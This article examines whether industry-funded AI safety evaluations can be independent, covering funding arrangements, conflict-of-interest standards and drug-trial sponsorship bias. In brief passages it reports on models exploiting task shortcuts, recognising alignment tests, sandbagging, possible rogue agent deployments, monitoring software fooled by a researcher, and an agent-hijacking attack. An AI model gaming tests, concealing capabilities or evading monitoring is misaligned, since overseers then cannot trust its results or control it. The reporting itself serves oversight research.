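# Can industry-funded AI safety research be independent? Funding, conflicts of interest and safeguards in evaluation work

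## What independence means in AI evaluation

Developers of advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, bring in outsiders to test whether those systems are dangerous. An outside evaluator is an organisation or researcher who tests a developer's models, or examines its safety practices, without being on its staff. The developer still supplies much of what the evaluator needs, including the unreleased model, free use of it, technical information and often a fee. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The promise was voluntary. Evaluators told NPR that the field has no standards for how they and the developers work together. The word "independent" can therefore describe many different arrangements.

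### Evaluation, audit and safety research

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The evaluator gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. One evaluation might pose laboratory problems in virology to find out how much the system would help someone who wanted to make a weapon. Another might set the system a long task and check whether it lies or acts outside its instructions. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) defines an automated evaluation as one in which a repeatable method scores each response without direct human judgement. A language model often does the scoring.

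Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which testing leads to fixes and then to more testing before that decision. Developers do some of this testing in-house. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, who objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside evaluation adds a second assessment to the developer's own, though the developer is usually still the first to read it.

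An audit covers more than an evaluation and is meant for different readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. At an AI company, this might mean checking how well the company protects its model from theft, how managers decided that a release was safe, and whether a figure for computing power is accurate. The assurance is for people who cannot check these things themselves, such as customers, investors, insurers and policymakers. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so they have a stake in the practice they recommend.

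The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, takes a narrower view of the role of outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) does not cover auditing and lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's tests, probing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or extra labor. Probing the safety claims comes closest to what most people would call independent testing when assessors choose their own methods, while those who supply extra labor serve the developer much as any contractor does.

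Safety research deals with more general questions, such as why models deceive and how anyone could detect it. Its audience is other researchers and the public, and product launches don't have to wait for its results. Developers are involved in this work too. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to use the company's next models before release. The company hoped they would study emerging risks and develop new evaluations. A finding about how models recognise a test can become part of the next test, so the same people often do both safety research and evaluation.

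### Conflict of interest and independence

Medicine faced the problem of industry money well before AI did. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (US Institute of Medicine, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action on a primary one. A doctor's primary interest may be the patient's welfare, while an AI evaluator's is an accurate account of the system's dangers. Secondary interests include income, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest.

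A conflict in this sense is a fact about someone's position, and it exists whether or not the money changes anything. Identifying one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional." Some researchers reply that critics should look at their results instead. The Institute's committee answered that most people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. This problem is especially acute in AI evaluation, because hardly anyone outside the developer can repeat a test on an unreleased model.

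Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The National Academies judge the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. They judge the possible harm by what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and how accountable the professional is for the decision.

AI evaluators have a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. METR's first-pass results for the model GPT-5.4 pointed to about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the work, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about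 6 hours. Nothing suggests that METR judged wrongly, but a less careful or more obliging evaluator could have counted those successes and reported the higher estimate.

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its methods, reach its own conclusions and publish them without the developer being able to stop or punish it. A professor who owns shares in a developer but tests only its public chatbot has a conflict of interest, though the developer cannot stop her from publishing. Even an unpaid evaluator is not independent if its contract requires the developer's consent to publish.

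Accountants, who are paid by the clients they audit, distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact means being objective and unbiased. Because nobody can observe this state of mind directly, the SEC, the US securities regulator, added an outward test in 2000. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. In 2020 the SEC explained that appearance matters in its own right because investors who doubt an auditor's independence have less confidence in the audited accounts, even if the accounts are sound.

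The IESBA, which writes an international code of ethics for accountants, also holds that "independence of mind is not enough". Its code lists five threats, and each has a likely form in AI evaluation. Self-interest arises from the evaluators' fee, self-review from checking a test they helped design, and advocacy from promoting the developer's case. Familiarity arises from friendship with the developer's staff, and intimidation from the fear of losing access.

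The Institute of Medicine's committee was wary of talk of merely "perceived" conflicts because it lets uninformed people accuse those who have acted properly. The accountants' test mostly avoids this problem because its hypothetical observer knows the facts, but it works only if someone discloses those facts.

### Why evaluators need the developer

To avoid the problems that ties to the developer cause, evaluators can buy access to the public product and test that. Many do, and the results have value, but such tests can miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues note that developers may use a dangerous system only internally or offer it to selected customers, and may withhold details of its risks so that criminals cannot exploit them. They also expect more capable models to become better at deceiving testers or underperforming on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

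Access to a developer's internal evidence can change how an evaluator interprets a result. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo also had the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning. According to OpenAI, 52% of the samples in that condition showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. An evaluator with only the answers would have missed those signs and reported just the reassuring result. By contrast, METR warned that it had limited information when evaluating OpenAI's earlier o3 model and that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2026),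 a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

Computing power is another reason. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator without enough computing power for the larger budget will understate the danger. Some experiments are impossible for most outside evaluators. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained a copy to be as harmful as possible to estimate the worst case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure for this, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work.

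The people who know a system best therefore also have the strongest reason to judge it favorably, and more impartial evaluators often know too little about it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) weighs conflicts of interest against the information and skill that a test requires, and divides the work of developing tests among governments, government contractors, grant-funded outsiders and AI developers.

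### From first contact to publication

A developer may have power over an outside evaluation at different stages of the work, through money, selection, scope, access, publication and the evaluators' future careers.

An evaluation begins when a developer with a model nearing release approaches an evaluator, or when researchers apply to the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developers judge which times and depths those are. The pool of evaluators is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate given to NPR. Where no law requires an outside evaluation, a developer that disliked an evaluator's last report can approach a different one or go without.

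The contract sets the terms for payment and confidentiality. Such contracts are written case by case, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees their terms. As of November 2025, OpenAI required its assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and offered all of them compensation, as direct payment or as credits for use of its models, though some declined. The company said that no payment depended on the findings. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do in biology, asks for funding in some engagements with companies and refuses it in others, and discloses which ones are funded. These terms rule out a bonus for a good result, but evaluators may still hope for another contract.

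Scope is the choice of what to examine and how. OpenAI distinguishes open-ended evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods, from reviews of its methodology and from sessions in which subject experts try out the model and fill in a survey. A methodology review can expose a badly designed test, but it starts from the questions the developer chose to ask. Scope also determines whether evaluators examine the company as well as the model, since an evaluator asked to assess only biological weapons risks won't assess the company's security against theft.

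Access includes which version of the model evaluators can test, what supporting information they receive and how much time they have. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the public release, and another without safety training or filters to see what would happen if someone got round the safeguards. Time is often the scarcest of the three. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four and cut down its assessment to fit, as NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Access can also be much deeper. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access.

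During testing, the evaluator chooses tasks, software tools and a computing budget, runs the model, and reads samples of its output for cheating, refusals and faulty questions. Developers also advise on this stage. OpenAI sends evaluators guidance on how to get a model's best performance, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. There is a good technical reason for this advice, since a poor set-up makes a model look weaker and therefore safer than it is, but it still comes from the company being tested. SecureBio protects itself in part by keeping some tasks entirely private, so it can check whether a model does suspiciously better on questions that have circulated.

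The evaluator then writes a draft and the developer reviews it, but the parties describe this review differently. OpenAI stated in 2025 that it would "review and approve" publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. SecureBio, which has tested several OpenAI models, says it lets developers point out confidential business information in its reports but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio's page is more recent and may reflect a different contract from the one OpenAI excerpted.

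The public may see a full report on the evaluator's website, a paragraph in the developer's system card (the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards), or both. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Someone who reads only the system card cannot tell which findings the developer considered irrelevant. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to prevent developers from taking its findings out of context.

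Career ties can compromise an evaluator's independence. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators must have expertise, which probably means that "their careers have crossed" with those of developers' staff. A tester who may want a job at the developer next year has something to lose from a harsh report, even if the tester's current employer takes no money from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. In a field this small, such a rule would also reduce the number of qualified people available.

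### Whether paid work can be independent

On one view, work that a developer pays for cannot be independent, whatever the terms of the contract, because the evaluator knows who is paying and who might pay again. The National Academies cite social science research in which even small gifts appear to sway decisions, sometimes without the recipient's knowledge, so an evaluator's sincere belief in their own fairness is weak evidence that they are fair. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, comes close to this view for a different reason. He told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms, and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* attributes the problem to how the money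 reaches evaluators, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead of paying evaluators individually.

The opposing view is that paid work can be independent if the terms are good. Companies pay their financial auditors, and investors rely on the audits because rules limit the auditors' other dealings with those companies. An evaluator that controls its methods and the text of its reports, discloses its funding and accepts no payment tied to results has blocked the most direct ways a fee could alter its findings. Refusing all company money would also make it harder to cover salaries and computing power, since Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Outside testing has done some good even under current conditions. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then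 fixed before release, although governments, unlike most evaluators, do not depend on developers' fees.

The first view is hard to apply to evaluators who take no fee. METR accepts no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, yet NPR reports its disclosure that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. If any such incentive rules out independence, then almost nobody with deep access is independent, paid or not, and banning fees would not solve the problem. The second view has a different gap, because most of the terms its supporters cite deal with money and publication rather than access, which was the issue in SecureBio's four days with Astra. Even Brundage and colleagues, who favour a private auditing industry, call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit.

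To judge whether an evaluator's terms are good enough, people also need to be able to read them. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements, one of which includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" in the confidential information an evaluator must protect. An evaluator with strong protections may therefore need the developer's permission to show them to anyone.

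## Who pays for outside evaluation and safety research

Most contracts between developers and evaluators are private, but system cards name many of the organisations that test AI models, and researchers have used the cards to find out who pays. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, links 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them and to those organisations' funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outside organisations did the other 166 or so, and the same ones recur in the cards of different developers. Some evaluators receive funding from a developer that they help with testing.

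The paper also tests whether the funding is more concentrated than chance would make it. A few funders would appear several times even if they were matched with evaluations at random, but the actual concentration was significantly greater, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly. The test doesn't identify the cause, though the small size of the field may be enough to explain it. Brundage and colleagues count only a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, so whoever funds METR is likely to appear wherever METR's tests do.

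The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of developers let companies answer that they had used outside organisations but preferred not to name them. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers of its o3 model. The count omits any test that a developer leaves out of its system card, so the true share of outside work could be higher than the study suggests, or lower if developers run many internal tests that they never mention. Hidden payments from developers would make their role as funders look smaller than it is. The count also doesn't measure effort, because a quick test and a three-month investigation are each recorded as one evaluation.

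### Contracts that the developer pays for

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is the largest known example of a developer paying its evaluator directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The figure is a forecast of each company's spending, not Accenture's fee.

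Anthropic regards direct payment as temporary. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it justified the arrangement by the "importance and urgency" of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the agreement is non-exclusive. Accenture can do similar work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic. But Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators, which would make it easier to drop Accenture.

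A firm of Accenture's size could probably survive losing one evaluation contract, which is an advantage over a small non-profit. But it also has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore endanger a relationship worth much more than the evaluation fee.

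On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter stating that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers or accept payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the joint business group fits badly with the letter. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic itself listed economic and operational independence from the evaluated company among four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models. A firm that is paid by Anthropic and runs a joint business with it does not seem to meet that condition.

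OpenAI's agreements are harder to classify. On 16 November 2026, it signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. A year earlier, OpenAI said it offered all its outside assessors payment or credits. Under the new agreement, Apollo will place six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions. OpenAI will supply unreleased models, training data, and the tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests. This support is costly to provide, whether or not OpenAI also pays a fee.

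Goodfire's role is closer to an ordinary contractor's. It analyses what happens inside a model while OpenAI trains it, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer TheZvi thought the arrangement seemed a lot like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of its findings, but a company can learn a great deal about its models from such work without the public finding out whether they are safe.

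A developer that pays for an evaluation gets expert labour and can name an outside evaluator in its system card, but it can also cut off the evaluator's income from that work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that after an unfavourable report the evaluator worries, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### Free access without a fee

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers and donations made at their direction. METR was previously open to gifts from individual employees, according to an undated fundraising post, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change closed a gap, because an employee with a stake in a company's success can have much the same interests as the company.

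METR also applies the no-payment rule to individual projects. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

METR accepts in-kind support from AI developers, who give it free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. METR calls this use "significant" but does not give its monetary value, so outsiders cannot compare it with the donations METR receives. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have also had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October 2026.

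This support has paid for some critical work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. As part of the project, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. Few companies would pay a contractor to announce such results, but these four gave METR the access it needed to do the work.

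AI companies can also withdraw evaluators' access or limit it from the start. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many of the November agreements, OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff the assessors speak to. OpenAI told critics that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

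### Developers' grants, fellowships and pooled money

Developers also fund outside safety research that doesn't involve testing a particular model for them. The largest grant with a published amount is OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to UK AISI, the fund started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when another £12 million brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money.

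The UK government announced the first grants at the same time, to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants can be as large as £1 million. OpenAI gets credit for supporting the field and can use the research, as anyone can. It can decline to contribute again, but this would shrink the fund for all applicants, so it would be a poor way to punish a single critic. Developers' money can still affect which topics researchers choose, even when a government body runs the programme.

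AISI also tests OpenAI's models, so one part of the institute benefits from a company that another part evaluates. The grant is for outside researchers and gives AISI's testers no obvious reason to be lenient with OpenAI, but AISI would find it awkward to lose a contributor of this size.

Researchers can't count on the fund to continue, either. The government promised a second round, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. When a grant like this ends, a researcher who used it to hire staff may have no obvious place to apply for more funding, except perhaps a developer.

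Some AI developers fund individual researchers through fellowships. OpenAI announced a pilot Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 that places outside researchers in the company for five months, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Who Governs AI Safety Now?* (2026). FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships* (2026) describes the support as funding and mentorship, and reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are expanding their own fellowships. Both accounts come from small commercial websites and are weaker evidence than the companies' own terms would be. Fellows gain money, advice and contacts, while the developer gets some research and a chance to assess them before deciding whether to offer them jobs.

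Companies can also pool their money, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which takes philanthropic donations too. The Meridian Institute at first operated the fund independently, according to Tech Policy Press, which proposes that the Forum expand it to pay for assessments. Pooling makes a researcher less dependent on any one company, because a developer that dislikes a finding cannot cut off the researcher without persuading whoever runs the pool. But it does not offset the interests that member companies share, such as avoiding expensive safety requirements. The fund's independence therefore depends heavily on who manages it.

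### Philanthropy

Donations allow METR to refuse company money. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organisation TED. RAND (2024) announced in October 2024 that the project had committed a combined total of about $38 million for METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and evaluate each new generation of advanced models before release. METR's later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

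In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is more than five times the $13.6 million in total contributions that its tax filing shows for 2024, as CNBC reports, though the comparison is a little rough because donors may take years to pay what they have promised. METR raised these commitments without relaxing its rule on company money.

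METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR needs people who can follow developers' increasingly complex arguments about safety, and it has to compete with the salaries those developers offer. More donations would help with salaries, but they can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to do the work.

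Philanthropic income can also fall suddenly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay based on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years, leaving enough for a little over two more years at that rate of spending. The drop in revenue may look worse than it was, because non-profits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor makes it, so a large grant in 2023 could have been meant to last. Even so, an organisation that depends on a few large gifts can wait a long time between them.

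In return for their money, donors mostly get information and influence over which work continues. METR sends its donors progress reports on its findings and the staff it has hired. Most donors don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than a developer to want a favourable result, although some own shares in developers. A donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may also prefer evidence of danger. Neither interest gives the donor control over a report, but both could affect whether the donor gives again.

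### Governments

Government evaluators have the least conflicted funding, because it comes from taxpayers. The main ones are AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

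OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent under an agreement that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. Publicly funded evaluators therefore don't need fees from developers, but they still depend on developers for access unless a law requires cooperation. A new administration can also cut an institute's budget or change its priorities.

Governments also pay outside organisations. METR lists AISI among its supporters and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess whether people could lose control of AI systems. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income. An evaluator with several such customers would be less vulnerable to pressure from any one developer, though public contracts usually come with their own conditions.

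### Investors and other customers

Some evaluators are businesses with investors. Vals AI, which CNBC calls an independent evaluator, builds tests of how well models perform in particular industries. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, having grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. The investors provide money before the company has enough customers, and they expect a return.

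Whether this helps independence depends on who the customers are. If banks, hospitals or law firms buy the results to choose between models, the evaluator profits from being right. If the main customers are developers, investors can add to the pressure to keep them happy. LMArena (2026), which runs a public platform for comparing models, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses, and the annualised value of that work passed $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after the services launched.

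The non-profit Epoch AI sells research to industry in a more limited way. It aims to charge at least as much as consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly its public research. It has also committed to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements, so readers can at least see which work a company helped to pay for.

### How the amounts compare

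METR's $71 million is a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, but the leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. In 2025 Tech Policy Press put the annual capital spending of top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion, so METR's commitments would equal less than 0.4% of the lowest figure. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation capacity averages at least $200 million a year, almost three times what METR raised in its best six months.

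OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project also looks small. TheZvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, several hundred times as much. Developers could easily afford to fund all the outside evaluation that now exists. They could also withdraw their funding without noticing the saving, while an evaluator that had hired staff with their money might have to close.

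| Arrangement | Example | What the payer or supporter gives | What it receives | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty | Fees and employee-like access | Testing, expertise and outside assessments | Future work, access and possibly other business |
| Free access | Developers and METR | Model use; at Anthropic also offices and hardware | Published assessments at no charge | Models, information and access to staff |
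| Developer's grant | OpenAI and the Alignment Project | $7.5 million (£5.6 million) | Public credit and research open to all | Future contributions |
| Fellowship | OpenAI's Safety Fellowship | Funding and mentorship for five months | Research and contact with possible recruits | A further place or a job |
| Pooled industry money | Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Contributions from companies and philanthropists | Research that no single company commissions | Each member's future contributions |
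| Philanthropy | METR's donors | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Progress reports and public research | Future donations |
| Government | CAISI and AISI | Public budgets, grants and contracts | Evidence for policy and security | Budgets and political support |
| Investors | Vals AI | $40 million in August 2026 | A share in the business | Further investment |
| Paying customers | LMArena's clients | Fees, at an annualised rate above $30 million | Evaluations of models they build or use | Future orders |

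## How sponsored studies come to favour the sponsor

Nobody has yet measured how much developers' money changes what outside evaluators find. Medicine has much better records of what happens when companies pay for tests of their own products. Since the mid-1990s, researchers comparing company-funded drug trials with other trials have found that the company-funded ones favour the sponsor more often, a pattern known as sponsorship bias.

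### The size of the bias in drug trials

The main summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

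Lundh and colleagues pooled 25 of the papers and found that sponsored studies reported favourable results on a product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio was slightly higher for overall conclusions, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) across 29 papers, though Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as weaker. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

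Sloppy research does not seem to explain why sponsored studies favour the sponsor. The reviewers compared the studies on standard signs of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients dropped out, and whether outcomes went unreported. Sponsored studies were no worse on any of these, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But a trial can pass all these checks and still compare the sponsor's drug with a weak alternative.

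Part of the gap arises when researchers write up their results. In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. At that ratio, if the conclusions matched the results in 80 of every 100 other studies, they would match in about 66 of every 100 sponsored ones.

More recent trials also tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials with only industry funding, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Making the protocol public made no clear difference, since 90% of the trials with a publicly available protocol also favoured the sponsor.

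### Whether sponsors simply have better products

These figures could have an innocent explanation. A company learns a lot about a drug before paying for a large trial, and it drops drugs that look weak. Its trials could succeed more often because it chose good drugs. If so, the independent trials would be testing less promising ones.

Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly can test this explanation. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected such trials for the newer schizophrenia drugs. They replaced the drug names in each abstract with "Drug A" and "Drug B", removed the doses, and asked two physicians which drug the abstract favoured. The physicians chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of 30 company-funded trials. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which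 manufacturer had paid. Olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone for the same patients, so the quality of the drugs cannot be the whole explanation.

*Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, which summarises an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, reports a similar result for other drugs. Trials funded by the maker of the drug under test were 4.64 times as likely to favour it as trials funded by the maker of the comparison drug. The estimate is rough (confidence interval 2.08 to 10.32), but even the low end is a large difference.

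Better products may still explain some of the gap between sponsored and independent trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reduced this problem by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which had similar treatments and patients. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data, commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit by about 10%, measured as a ratio of odds ratios (0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96). Cochrane's larger figure of 27% measures how often results were favourable, and a small exaggeration of the benefit can turn many borderline results into favourable ones.

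Industry funding does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal research on cholesterol drugs, found that the studies without industry funding reported larger benefits. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials would lose money if it overestimated a drug's benefits, while an academic may need a striking result to publish. AI developers also have good reason to want accurate results from tests that guide their own engineering, but less reason when a test's main purpose is to reassure other people.

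### How design choices favour the sponsor

Heres and colleagues also read the full trial reports to find out how so many sponsors could win. Most of the problems they found were subtle choices. They did not accuse the companies of fraud, and they could not prove that any of these choices had changed a result. The same choices arise in AI evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it and how people interpret the results.

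Sponsors can choose what to compare their product with, and few drug companies agree to a fair comparison with a rival's product. Flacco (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, found only three truly antagonistic comparisons among 182 industry-funded head-to-head trials. The choice of patients also matters. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs arrived, so a trial comparing it with one of them would put risperidone at a disadvantage if it admitted patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

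In AI evaluation, a developer can choose which version of a model evaluators see, and one with its safety training intact may refuse to answer questions about weapons. The baseline also matters, because a new model may add little danger compared with a rival's model already on sale but a great deal compared with a search engine. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions that the evaluator tested, and that an updated model needs a new assessment.

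A drug company can also choose a dose that makes its rival's drug look bad. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more side effects without helping patients more. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, but some competitors allowed up to 12 mg in theirs. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg.

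In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of dose is elicitation, the effort that goes into drawing out a capability. It includes the computing budget, software tools, instructions and number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test showed how much the budget alone can matter. Low effort helps a developer make its model look safe, while high effort helps it sell a coding assistant. The same company may want to do both, so readers need to compare the effort behind its safety tests with the effort behind the performance figures it advertises.

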